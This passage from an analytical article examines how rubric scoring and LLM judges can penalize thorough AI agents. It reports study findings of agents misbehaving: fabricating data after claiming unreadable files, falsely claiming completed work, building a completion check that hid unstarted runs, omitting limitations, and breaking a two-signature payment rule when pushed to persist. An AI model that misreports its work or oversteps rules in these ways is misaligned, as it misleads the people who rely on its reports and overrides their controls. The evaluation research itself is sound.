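*HANDBOOK.md* also reports a more lenient score that allows one failed criterion per attempt. In the example above, the stronger model would still score lower under this rule. It would pass 88% of the time with 20 checks, while the other model would pass 92% of the time with 5, because both are allowed one failure but the stronger model faces four times as many checks.

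A pass mark below 100% can still change an agent's rank a great deal. To pass a task in *EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, an agent needs an overall score of at least 85%, with no component of the rubric below 3. Rankings by average score and by pass rate mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90, but the agent Qwen Code running GPT-6 Sol ranks seventeenth by average score and eighth by pass rate. This probably means that it finished many tasks but did very poorly on some others. The gap is not evidence that differences in coverage caused the change in rank.

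### When the rubric fails correct work

The same multiplication applies to mistakes in the rubric or by the judge. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* that ten checks, each wrongly failing 5% of correct outputs, would together pass only about 60% of them, even though someone inspecting any single check would notice little wrong.

The researchers tested this with security reports on 12 invented cloud systems, each with two planted weaknesses. They prepared correct reports and versions with one flaw. A rubric of six hand-written checks passed 96% of the correct reports, while a rubric of twelve checks written by Claude Opus passed 4%. Both rubrics rejected every flawed report, and changing the judge model moved the pass rates by only a few percentage points.

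In a larger set of 108 reports, multiplying the pass rates of the individual checks predicted the overall pass rate for correct reports to within 2 percentage points, across 12 versions of the rubric. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the checks err independently, because a check that fails every correct report makes both the predicted and actual rates zero. For one model-written rubric, changing the scoring rule to allow one failed check raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%, with the same verdicts on each check.

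Most of these false failures penalized correct reports for leaving something out. One check required the report to recommend disabling anonymous access, although recommendations were not part of the task. A longer report with recommendations would have scored higher, so in this part of the study, strict grading favored extra content.

The same researchers found the opposite pattern on RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators had marked which ones contained unsupported statements. With three general checks for faithfulness, 77.5% of the faithful responses passed and 92.5% of the unfaithful ones were caught. With ten, those figures were 41.2% and 95.0%. One check, against conclusions that went beyond what the source directly supported, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run.

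That check is a prohibition that a response can fail only by drawing a conclusion. Answering a question from several passages usually requires some synthesis, which the annotators had accepted. An answer that copied one sentence would have been less likely to fail under this rubric, though Asgari and colleagues did not compare more complete answers with less complete ones.

To find the checks responsible, they used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who jointly produced it. When an output must pass every check, the checks that fail it split the responsibility equally, so if three fail it, each gets a third. A check's shares on flawed outputs add up to its credit for catching mistakes, and its shares on correct outputs add up to its blame for failing good work.

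Suppose a correct report fails only check D, and a flawed report fails checks B, C and D. D gets a full point of blame for the first failure and a third of a point of credit for the second. Deleting D would let the correct report pass, and the flawed one would still fail B and C. Doing the same calculation separately for long and short correct outputs would show whether conditional criteria and prohibitions account for the long ones' failures.

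The study also found that models tend to remove the checks that protect coverage. After seeing 36 labelled reports, Opus had added a check that the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The rubric then caught every report that omitted a weakness the rubric's authors had not anticipated. When the researchers asked Opus to review the rubric without labels, it deleted this check from nearly every version, in one case calling it vague. After four rounds, the rubric caught 25% of those omissions in one run and 8% in another. A developer who lets a model revise a rubric without labels could lose the coverage requirement that keeps minimal reports from passing.

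### Penalties and the floor at zero

Many rubrics subtract points for mistakes instead of giving credit for avoiding them. An influential example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, with criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) sets out the official formula for one conversation:

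```
score = (points of all criteria met, positive and negative) / (total of positive points)
```

The divisor leaves out the negative points, so a perfect response scores 1, and a response with enough mistakes scores below 0. HealthBench averages these scores over all conversations and reports an average below 0 as 0.

*MA-Bench* uses the same formula without clipping. In its worked example, a rubric has three positive items worth 9, 5 and 2 points and one wrong move worth −9. A brief that meets the first two items and avoids the wrong move scores 0.875. A fuller brief that meets all three but makes the wrong move scores half as much, 0.44.

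If a brief can include a 2-point item only by discussing a subject on which it might make a 9-point mistake, including the item raises its expected score only when the chance of the mistake is below 22%. For a 5-point item, the limit is 56%. Models made 28% of the listed mistakes that carried a −9 penalty. At that rate, including the 5-point item would raise the expected score, but including the 2-point item would lower it.

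The *MA-Bench* results contain one very small reversal of this kind. Kimi K3 met more of the positive items than GPT-6 Astra (50.7% against 48.9%) but scored lower (0.481 against 0.485). Kimi K3 made 5.0 listed wrong moves per brief, while GPT-6 Astra made 3.1. A rough calculation from the weights suggests that these mistakes lowered Kimi K3's score by about 0.05 and GPT-6 Astra's by about 0.03, enough to explain the change in order. The gap between the two scores is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, and the penalties are for commissions, not missing details.

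Some researchers clip each response separately. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) does this in its account of the scoring, and so do Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *M★*, a paper on memory for AI agents. The difference can change which model wins:

| | First response | Second response | Average | Average after clipping each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
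| Model Y | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Model Y has the higher plain average, but Model X wins if the scorer clips each response's score at zero, because Model X's harmful second response then counts the same as a blank one. Clipping only the overall average keeps Model Y ahead and hides much less, since it changes a result only when a model's average over the whole benchmark is negative.

Clipping each response's score at zero also counteracts the effect that makes thorough answers score lower. Once a response has reached zero, further mistakes don't lower its score, so a model may as well add more content in the hope of earning points. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, leaves scores unclipped for a similar reason. It argues that a wrong answer with added fabrications is misleading and should score below an unhelpful one. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also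 keep negative scores, because a floor would hide the wrong moves their penalties are meant to catch.

A floor can also hide omissions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric for a user with neck pain. One criterion takes away 5 points if the response does *not* advise seeking professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness worsen. The other two criteria shown are worth 9 and 6 points. On these three criteria, a blank response would score −5 out of 15, or −0.33, and clipping would raise it to 0. Like the pitfall about side effects, this criterion belongs with the affirmative criteria in the formula for expected scores.

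Dividing by positive points alone also means that the same penalty can lower the score more on one rubric than on another. *PRBench* proposes a normalized score that adds the total possible penalty to both the numerator and the denominator. For a rubric with 10 positive points and 30 points of possible penalties, the original formula lowers the score by 1.0 for a 10-point mistake and gives a blank response 0. The normalized formula lowers the score by 0.25 for the same mistake and gives a blank response 0.75. Normalization makes scores less sensitive to whether a criterion is worded as a fault or as the absence of one, but it once again gives credit for doing nothing.

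HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark, lowers the scores of long responses even when the extra text contains no mistakes. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the benchmark subtracts 0.0294 from a response's score for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. Past that length, another 1,000 characters of accurate text must gain about 3% of the rubric's positive points to offset the deduction, and a correct detail that no criterion mentions lowers the score.

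## How judges find more missing items in more detailed work

The calculations so far assume that the judge applies every criterion as written. But judges make mistakes, and some lower a detailed output's score more than a short one's, because the detailed output gives the judge more to find fault with. Other mistakes favor the detailed output.

### Judges that add requirements

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* tested 18 models as judges on 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion, 1,615 from research reports and 843 from coding agents' trajectories. People had labelled whether each output met its criterion. The researchers scored the models by their balanced accuracy against these labels, which gives equal weight to agreement on met and unmet criteria. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the best judge of research reports, at 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 was the best judge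 of coding, at 89.4%.

The researchers read the judges' explanations of their wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of mistake. In *partial satisfaction*, a judge passes an output that contains only part of what the criterion requires. For example, one criterion required a table row to include a study's title, a statistical test and a measure of diversification, but Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the study's market, period and main conclusion instead. In *requirement expansion*, a judge demands something the criterion does not ask for. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described GitHub's filter for code that matches public code, because the answer never called the filter a necessary mitigation.

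Partial satisfaction probably helps outputs that attempt a lot and leave gaps. A lenient judge might accept eight renewal dates out of ten as good enough, but is less likely to accept two. Requirement expansion can hurt the same outputs. If a judge decides that every contract entry should also name a signatory, it can find more missing signatories in an output that has more entries.

In the example with 100 contracts, the stronger model scored 91 and the weaker model 94. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 5% of the complete entries for lacking some further detail. The stronger model loses about 4 points on its 81 complete entries and the weaker model less than 1 on its 14, so the gap grows from 3 points to just over 6.

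GPT-5.4 made a different mistake with coding agents, "frequently turning optional or untriggered conditions into requirements". A judge that does this would read "state the renewal date of every contract the report lists" as "state the renewal date of every contract". The minimal output would then fail a check it should pass by leaving the contract out. If the judge wrongly failed 5% of the untriggered checks in the example, the weaker model would lose 4 points on its 80 untriggered checks and the stronger model half a point on its 10. The stronger model would then lead 90.5 to 90. In this example, the stronger model scores higher if the error rate is above about 4.3%.

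The same correction can be added to the formula for expected scores. An agent gains from leaving a conditional criterion untriggered only if the judge marks untriggered criteria as failed less often than the agent fails triggered ones. If an agent meets 70% of the conditional criteria it triggers, the advantage disappears when the judge wrongly marks 30% of the untriggered ones as failed.

The researchers do not count either kind of requirement expansion, so the net effect on thorough outputs is unknown, though it probably depends on the judge. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was permissive and often accepted near matches, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. On average, the three leading judges' wrong verdicts overlapped by only 16.1% for research reports and 20.6% for coding. Two developers who use the same rubric with different judges may therefore penalize different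 outputs.

Even a fairly accurate judge can report many false failures when most of the work is good. The coding agents met 698 of the 843 criteria. A judge that caught all 145 real failures but also wrongly marked 10% of the met criteria as failures would report about 215 failures, about a third of them false.

Better instructions might help with untriggered conditions, but they are hard to write, as the study's own instructions illustrate. Its human annotators had to avoid adding requirements but also needed affirmative evidence to mark a criterion as met. These rules conflict when a report lists no contracts, because it then offers no affirmative evidence that it dates the contracts it lists. The prompt for judging coding agents is clearer, telling the judge to fail an agent that broke a requirement or did not follow it "when it should apply". GPT-5.4 still made the mistake with that instruction.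 The instructions for the demise criterion in GDP.xlsx are more specific because they state the verdict for the untriggered case.

A general instruction to be strict had no consistent effect. On a fifth of the data, the researchers told judges to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. On coding, this lowered Kimi K2.6's accuracy by 9.2 points and raised Qwen3.5-27B's by 11.8.

Taking a majority vote over repeated verdicts helped most judges a little, but it can't correct a consistent misreading. If a judge usually treats a condition as a requirement, more votes would make it do so more often. GPT-OSS-120B was usually wrong on about 20% of the coding criteria. On those, a single verdict was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of nine verdicts was never right.

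Judges that compare two outputs can add their own preferences to a rubric, as well as their own requirements. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests for this with simple tasks, such as comparing the numbers 66 and 11. In one pair, both responses are correct, but only the first meets the completeness criterion and only the second meets the concision criterion. The rubric doesn't rank the two criteria, so a judge that follows it should decline to name a winner. If a judge picks the concise response anyway, the complete one loses because of a preference that isn't in the rubric.

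### Small faults in code that works

Reviewers might also notice minor faults only once the main work is done. Few would complain about the documentation of a program that doesn't run. METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do, has relevant data, although it collected the data to answer a different question. Its August 2025 *Research Update* compared automated tests with human review as ways of grading the same code.

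The agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that is now well out of date. It attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR checked the agent's work with tests those developers had written for their own solutions, which the agent had not been shown. The agent passed on 38% of attempts, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and judged that the projects could not have accepted any of them as they stood.

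| Fault found by the reviewers | Code that failed the tests (11) | Code that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

The reviewers found secondary faults about as often in code that failed as in code that passed. By the table's percentages, both groups had about three of the four secondary faults on average, so in this small sample the reviewers did not become pickier once the code worked. But the broken code would have been rejected anyway, while at least three of the four working pull requests were rejected only because of secondary faults.

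If METR had used the five faults as a rubric and scored the share avoided, working code would have beaten broken code, because it had fewer faults in total. But an empty pull request would have tied with three of the four that passed the tests and beaten the fourth. All 15 pull requests had at least three faults, and the four that passed had 13 between them, so three had exactly three and the other had four. An empty pull request would also have three, because it would lack the function, tests and documentation but contain no code to format badly or make hard to maintain.

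METR did not score its results this way, and four pull requests are too few to support a general claim. But the calculation shows that the problem can arise with ordinary, sensible criteria. Two of the five criteria apply only to code that exists, and the agent failed them often enough to cancel the credit for making the program work.

METR's estimates of repair time distinguish the cases much better. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make a pull request acceptable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. Starting from an empty pull request would mean doing the whole task, which took 1.3 hours. The estimates are rough, since METR's staff made them by comparing the agent's code with the accepted solution. But unlike the fault count, they show that working code with poor documentation saves a developer most of the work.

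A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), had project maintainers review solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues that grades code with tests. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 contributions. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

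Both comparisons show that a grader who checks more things rejects more work. A model graded only by tests can therefore look much better than one graded by a reviewer, even if the second model wrote better code.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

An agent that does more has more to disclose, and a judge with access to the log can find every action the agent's report leaves out.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* measured these omissions in 5,115 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. On average, the claims in an agent's final report left out 90.6% of its logged actions.

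Measuring omissions as a rate usually keeps people from being penalized for doing more work. Missing two items out of twenty gives a better rate than missing one out of five, although the count is higher. A rate helps less here because reports are short and each claim can match only one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. An agent with those numbers omits at least 93% of its actions, while an agent that took ten actions and made four claims could omit as few as 60%. The busier agent would need to make 24 claims to match that. The paper acknowledges that omission is so high partly because the agents take so many actions.

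Most of the missing actions don't belong in a report. A developer has little use for a list of every file the agent opened, yet the measure gives a file read the same weight as a forced push, which can overwrite other people's work. Irreversible commands like that made up only 0.3% of the actions in the full set of sessions. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where a developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A high rate is therefore weak evidence that an agent hid something important. A criterion that requires the report to mention any deleted files would be a better test, though it would apply only when the agent had deleted files.

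A related question is whether an agent that discloses some weaknesses in a research report gets blamed for the ones it leaves out. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 research projects to each of eight combinations of model and agent software. A judge running on Claude Opus 5 looked for faults in the report, code, data and logs from each of the 800 runs, and a second pass sorted these faults into 45 failure patterns. One pattern, leaving out a limitation that invalidates the findings, turned up in 498 runs.

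In one example, GLM-5.2 studied what keeps small businesses from adopting digital technology. It built a model that ranked the barriers and put a lack of skills first. Its report listed five limitations, but the judge faulted it for omitting two that mattered more. The first was that GLM-5.2 had chosen the model's weights by hand, so the ranking mostly reflected which weight it had made largest. The second was that the report never addressed prediction error, the quantity the original study had measured.

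The first complaint is fair, since a reader who didn't know about the weights would mistake the ranking for a finding. The second is more doubtful, because GLM-5.2 may not have had enough information to identify the quantity the judge was checking for. Fei and colleagues gave the agents the background and the open question but withheld the original study's results.

Neither charge depends on the five limitations that GLM-5.2 did list. A report with no limitations section would have left out the same two, and by the pattern's definition it should receive the same label. It's uncertain whether it would in practice, because Fei and colleagues don't publish separate rates for reports with and without the section. They describe one report, also by GLM-5.2, that had neither a limitations section nor a review of its own work. Where the review should have been, the agent had left a note that it was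 "to be filled in". They use this run to illustrate a different pattern, superficial self-review, and don't say whether it also received the label for missing limitations. The instructions for the open-ended projects required both sections, so a report couldn't avoid all criticism by leaving them out.

Two other patterns do depend on disclosure. In 660 runs, the agent found a severe flaw while reviewing its own work but delivered the work without fixing it. This was the most common failure in the study. In 486 runs, the agent acknowledged contrary evidence and then ignored it in its conclusions. One agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network. It called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its review because the neural network had barely learned anything, but it still opened the abstract with the simple model's 22.4% lower error.

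The judge could not have given either label to an agent that never noticed the broken comparison. It could instead have charged that agent with missing a fatal error during review, a pattern that appeared in 502 runs. Staying silent would have replaced one fault with another and left the reader worse off. The judge's instructions count a flaw that an agent names but does not fix as a problem, and give no credit for naming it. This is reasonable for studying why research agents fail, but training a model on such a score would do little to encourage it to admit problems it couldn't solve.

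The results by model fit this pattern. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the least likely to leave a flaw it had identified uncorrected (60 of 100 runs) and the most likely to omit a critical limitation (79). Claude Opus 4.8 left an identified flaw uncorrected in 84 runs and omitted a critical limitation in 60. One explanation is that Gemini wrote down fewer of its problems.

The judge in this study was also told to find 25 to 40 distinct issues per run, or 16 to 20 when something like a single fatal bug limited the run. If an automatic check rejected the judge's write-up, the next attempt had to contain at least five more issues. The judge therefore had to list more issues for a fuller run, whatever its quality, than for one that failed early.

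The quota does not seem to have reversed the ranking. Fei and colleagues counted each pattern at most once per run, and the second pass left some issues unlabelled. Claude Opus 4.8 delivered broken or missing files in only 8 runs and had the fewest failures overall (1,396). Qwen3.7-Max did so in 54 runs and had the most failures (1,818). In a check of 50 runs, human experts agreed with about 85% of the judge's labels, so roughly one in seven was probably wrong. It is unknown whether the wrong labels fell mainly on the fuller runs.

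### Credit for content that is missing

Judges also err in the agent's favor. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, the lenient model that checked agents' work accepted 66 of 99 sampled claims, while a person accepted 36.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) found a more extreme form of this in rubric grading, which they named *vacuous credit*, where the judge passes a criterion although the required content is completely absent. In their example, a patient asks how often to attend check-ups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires a question about where the patient lives. The response mentions that guidelines differ between regions but contains no schedule and no question, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

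Vacuous credit favors short, vague responses over detailed ones because a response only has to sound relevant to earn it, whereas partial satisfaction requires part of the answer.

Fan and Yoon measured this using 1,000 responses that had been credited with meeting a criterion during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each response. In one, it removed everything needed to meet the criterion but kept the general remarks around it. In the other, it removed only general remarks. Two small models then judged the originals and the copies.

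| Judge | Still credited after losing the required content | Still credited after losing general remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

If the judges had graded correctly, the first column would be close to zero. Some of the edits may have left traces of the required content, but that seems unlikely to explain rates this high. Larger judges may do better. Fan and Yoon tested these two because they had used them to provide rewards in training.

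Errors of this size could make thorough work score lower on a rubric that would otherwise reward it. In the earlier example with 50 points for affirmative criteria, full coverage earned 40 of those points and lost 11 on conditional criteria and prohibitions. If the judge also credits 58% of the affirmative criteria whose content is missing, an agent that covers none of the work gets 29 points for them. Full coverage then adds only 11 points, which the 11-point loss cancels. If the judge credits more than 58%, covering more lowers the score.

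Both judges in the experiment exceeded that rate, but their figures don't apply directly here because the edited responses still discussed the right subject and the originals had already earned credit. A blank response would surely get much less credit. The calculation is more relevant to comparing a full answer with a vague one that touches on every topic in the rubric.

Fan and Yoon also found signs of the problem when they trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, using each small judge in turn to provide the reward. The rewards rose during training, while scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The training method compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A single point of vacuous credit can lift a response above that average, so training reinforces a response it should have discouraged.

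Their remedy has the judge score each criterion on three things: whether the response satisfies it, whether the response contains the required content, and whether evidence supports that content. The lowest of the three scores counts. A response that never asks where the patient lives should therefore get nothing for that criterion, even if the judge is inclined to call it satisfied. On PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, models trained with the full method scored 6 to 20 percentage points higher than models trained with an ordinary judge. The method also revises the rubric during training and adds a separate reward for including relevant facts, so the improvement can't be credited to the three scores alone.

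## What comparisons between models show

If a rubric penalizes agents for gaps in the work they include, agents that do more of the required work should score worse on criteria about faults. Benchmarks that score completeness and faults separately allow a rough check. In each comparison, though, an agent may have more faults because it is less accurate, not because it attempts more.

### Nine agents writing research papers

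Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, gave nine agents 15 open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions that a good follow-up had to meet. For each problem, every agent ran experiments in code and submitted a paper with its code and logs, for a total of 135 submissions.

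A *direction-specific* rubric checks for the required deliverables and for the results the scientist wanted. An *integrity* rubric checks whether the work can be trusted, for example whether the numbers in the paper match the logs. Both rubrics consist of small questions called nodes, and the agents could read all the conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra, one of the nine agents, was also the judge. It graded each submission four times, and a node passed if at least three of the four verdicts were favorable.

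| Agent | Direction-specific nodes passed | Integrity nodes passed | Submissions passing every integrity node |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.62% | 97.77% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.00% | 90.38% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.89% | 88.73% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 71.00% | 66.50% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.83% | 59.50% | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.15% | 65.26% | 0 of 15 |
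| Kimi K3 | 52.86% | 57.36% | 0 of 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.76% | 64.65% | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 44.25% | 54.41% | 0 of 15 |

Claude Opus 5 passed 15 percentage points more of the direction-specific nodes than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 5 points fewer of the integrity nodes. Its thoroughness seems to have lowered its integrity score. The integrity rubric could well have this effect, since a paper that reports fewer results has fewer numbers that can contradict its logs.

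In 33 of the 36 possible pairs among the nine agents, however, the agent that did better on one rubric also did better on the other. The exceptions are Opus 5 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Opus 5 against the older Opus 4.8, and Kimi K3 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-6 Astra led on both rubrics. It may have graded its own work generously, but Opus 5.5 came second on both without that advantage.

Attempting more work could still add errors. A better agent probably attempts more and also makes fewer mistakes, so its overall accuracy could hide this effect. The effect can't have been large for GPT-6 Astra, which failed only about 2% of the integrity nodes.

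Lower accuracy is the more likely explanation for Opus 5. Claude Fable 5, from the same company and running in the same agent software, did more of the required work, yet its pass rate on the integrity nodes was 7 points higher. Opus 5's kinds of fault weren't distinctive either. Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories and counted the submissions in each. They found false claims of completed work in 11 of Opus 5's submissions and 9 of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, and mismatches between the paper and the code in 12 and 13, respectively. The counts for all seven categories add up to 44 for Opus 5 and 45 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

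Opus 5's lower integrity rate would also rarely put it behind in a combined score. In a weighted average of the two pass rates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would overtake it only if integrity carried about three-quarters of the weight, while Opus 4.8 would overtake it at about 54%.

Strict grading reverses the ranking of one pair of agents. Opus 5.5 passed more nodes than GPT-5.6 Sol on both rubrics, but four of its submissions passed every integrity node, compared with six of Sol's. The category counts add up to 14 for each agent, but Opus 5.5's faults were spread over 11 failing submissions and Sol's over 9. When every node must pass, a single fault fails a submission, so the same number of faults fails more submissions if they are more spread out. With the pass mark at 90% of the nodes, nine of each agent's submissions passed. A difference of two submissions out of 15 could easily be chance, and the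 counts don't link Opus 5.5's extra failures to extra content.

Agents did not avoid failures on the direction-specific rubric by leaving work out. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. Some of these records, such as a training log for each random seed, come from experiments, so an agent that runs more experiments has more logs to submit. But an agent that ran no experiments would also fail, because the rubric requires the logs.

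A mistake by Claude Fable 5 comes closer to a conditional omission. The model planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then built a completion check from that program's list of runs, so the check reported that 41 of 41 runs had finished, although four planned runs had never started. A judge that compares the work with the plan can find this gap. If Fable 5 had planned only one setting, the judge would have found no mismatch, though the model might have failed a direction-specific node for testing too little.

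Execution time is weak evidence on whether doing more lowers scores. On the same problem, agents that ran longer tended to pass fewer integrity nodes (Somers' D = −0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1 where negative values mean longer runs tend to score lower). But the slowest agents were also among the weakest, and there was no clear link within one agent's submissions (−0.02). Time is also a poor proxy for coverage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the longest median run, at 19.5 hours, but passed the second-fewest direction-specific nodes.

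Parts of the paper's discussion of time still describe an earlier set of 105 submissions. For example, the discussion describes GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with submissions that pass the integrity check, but the full results list three. The two values of Somers' D above come from the paper's table, which appears to cover all 135 submissions.

### Consulting reports and missing files

A study of management consulting tasks seems to show a clearer reversal. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's o3-deep-research and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The first version of the study, from May 2026, had 42 tasks. Former consultants scored every response from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution and format. They also applied a list of yes-or-no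 checks written for each task.

| First version, 42 tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | o3-deep-research | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required files produced (10 tasks) | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Responses with missing sections | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Data integrity score of 2 or more | 42.9% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Yes-or-no checks passed | 46.3% | 59.7% | 57.8% |
| Mean rubric score (0–3) | 1.65 | 1.97 | 1.81 |

Claude was the only agent that reliably delivered the files, and it had the lowest mean score. The agent with the highest mean, o3, left out required sections most often and produced fewer than a third of the files.

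These figures do not all cover the same responses. Only ten tasks required a file, but the data integrity rates cover all 42 responses from each agent, so Claude's 42.9% is 18 out of 42. Claude's data problems could therefore be mostly in tasks that did not require a file. The difference in missing sections is also small, with eight responses for o3 and six for Claude.

Claude passed the fewest yes-or-no checks, many of which test for specific results that a response had to contain, so it was not more complete in general, either. Its lead in producing files partly reflects how the agents ran their code. Claude could run its code in an environment with direct access to the files, while Gemini had to put its code in the text of its report for the benchmark's software to extract and run. Gemini's code repeatedly misused a library for making Word documents, so a well-researched response could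 still lack its file.

The consultants' comments give a plainer reason for Claude's low data integrity. Asthana and colleagues used a language model to tag the comments by type of failure. By these tags, consultants reported in 20 of the 42 tasks that Claude claimed it could not read the input files, compared with one task for o3 and two for Gemini. Claude then often invented or estimated the missing values. Tags for fabricated data appeared in 22 of Claude's tasks, 14 of o3's and 8 of Gemini's. The tags are only approximate, but these failures explain Claude's low data integrity much better than any penalty for doing more, since a made-up revenue figure is a fault in a report of any length.

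Claude may still have lost some points for adding things. Comments about irrelevant or forbidden material appeared in 34 of its tasks, compared with 12 for o3 and 22 for Gemini. It did worst on tasks with a rigid output structure, where its combined score averaged 26 out of 100 and the other agents' averaged 62. One such task requires a single block of structured data with "No explanations, no comments, no additional keys". Adding a helpful paragraph there is a real fault, because the client said the committee would reject anything else. It's hard to say how much of the gap came from unwanted additions, because there were only nine structured tasks and so much trouble reading files.

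In the study, one serious fault can cancel a whole response's score. The combined score gives half its weight to the yes-or-no checks and half to the rubric, but falls to zero if any of the five rubric scores is zero. That happened to 14 of Claude's responses, 10 of Gemini's and 2 of o3's. Without this rule, Claude's average would rise from 42.0 to 50.7, while o3's would stay at 62.6. The rule therefore accounts for a little over 40% of the gap between them, but all three agents would rank in the same order without it.

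A later version with 70 tasks ranked the models in the same order on the combined score but not on acceptance, which requires a rubric mean of at least 2.5, no zeros and at least 80% of the checks passed. In the earlier version, Gemini led with 21.4% of its responses accepted, while Claude and o3 had 9.5% each. In the larger set, o3 led with 15.7%, and the other two had 12.9% each. Strict pass rates on a few dozen tasks are too unstable to show which agent is penalized for thoroughness.

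### The same models, told to keep going

Both studies compare different models, so differences in ability always confound the comparison. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) instead compared each of 12 open models with itself on office tasks in which a rule blocked full completion. In one task, a research grant payment needed two signatures but had only one, and nobody who could sign was available. The agent could stop and report the problem, or break the rule and pay.

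Each model attempted every task under two conditions. Without persistence, the run ended when the agent stopped. With persistence, the agent had instructions to see the task through, and the software sent it back to work up to six times. Persistence raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41. A program then checked whether the agent had changed the item that the rule protected, so the results didn't depend on a judge's preferences.

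In 439 of 4,656 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only with persistence. The published violation rates imply that in 83 pairs it broke the rule only without persistence, which is a useful measure of chance because each condition ran only once per task and model. With persistence, the violation rate rose from 32.2% to 43.6% when the rule was in an internal document, and from 4.7% to 8.5% when the user had stated it directly.

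The instruction to finish seems to have caused most of the increase in violations. Lower ability can't explain the increase, because the models were the same. Having more turns was not the main reason either, since half of the 439 violations came before the software had first sent the agent back to work. In a separate set of runs, the software returned the agent to the task without telling it to continue. Violations then rose significantly for only one of the 12 models, and only when the rule was in a document.

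This is good evidence that pushing an agent toward completion produces more errors of commission, but weaker evidence about rubrics. The tasks guarantee a conflict between finishing and obeying the rule, which most office work does not. The faults were also serious enough that a scorer should penalize them. When agents were pushed to persist, 98.3% of document-rule violations came after the agent had seen the rule, so these were not cases of thorough agents losing points for details they had missed.

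In one small case in the benchmark, doing less improves a model's ranking. Without persistence, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b broke document rules in 59.8% of runs, compared with 64.9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, so the smaller model looks slightly safer. But it used none of the work tools in 19.1% of these runs, compared with 5.7% for the larger model, and an agent that doesn't use them can hardly change the protected item. Excluding those runs, the rate of rule-breaking is about 74% for the smaller model and about 69% for the larger one.

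The gap in the original rates is small enough to be chance, but inaction helps here for the same reason it helped the idle agent on τ-bench. Lee and colleagues guard against this with versions of each task without a rule. On these versions, gpt-oss-20b did the requested work in 63.9% of runs, the lowest rate of any model.

GLM 5.3, like GPT-6 Astra on the research papers, showed no sign of a tradeoff between doing the work and avoiding faults. It did the requested work in 94.3% of the runs without a rule, the highest rate of any model. Even when told to keep going, it broke document rules in only 1.0% of runs.

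### Essays with more mistakes and better marks

Teachers faced this problem long before anyone graded AI agents. *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)*, from No More Marking, a company that runs writing assessments for schools, describes it in an assessment of about 4,000 school essays on the Battle of Hastings. The company had an AI system pick out and check every factual claim in a sample of the essays. On average, essays with more false statements received better marks from the teachers and AI judges.

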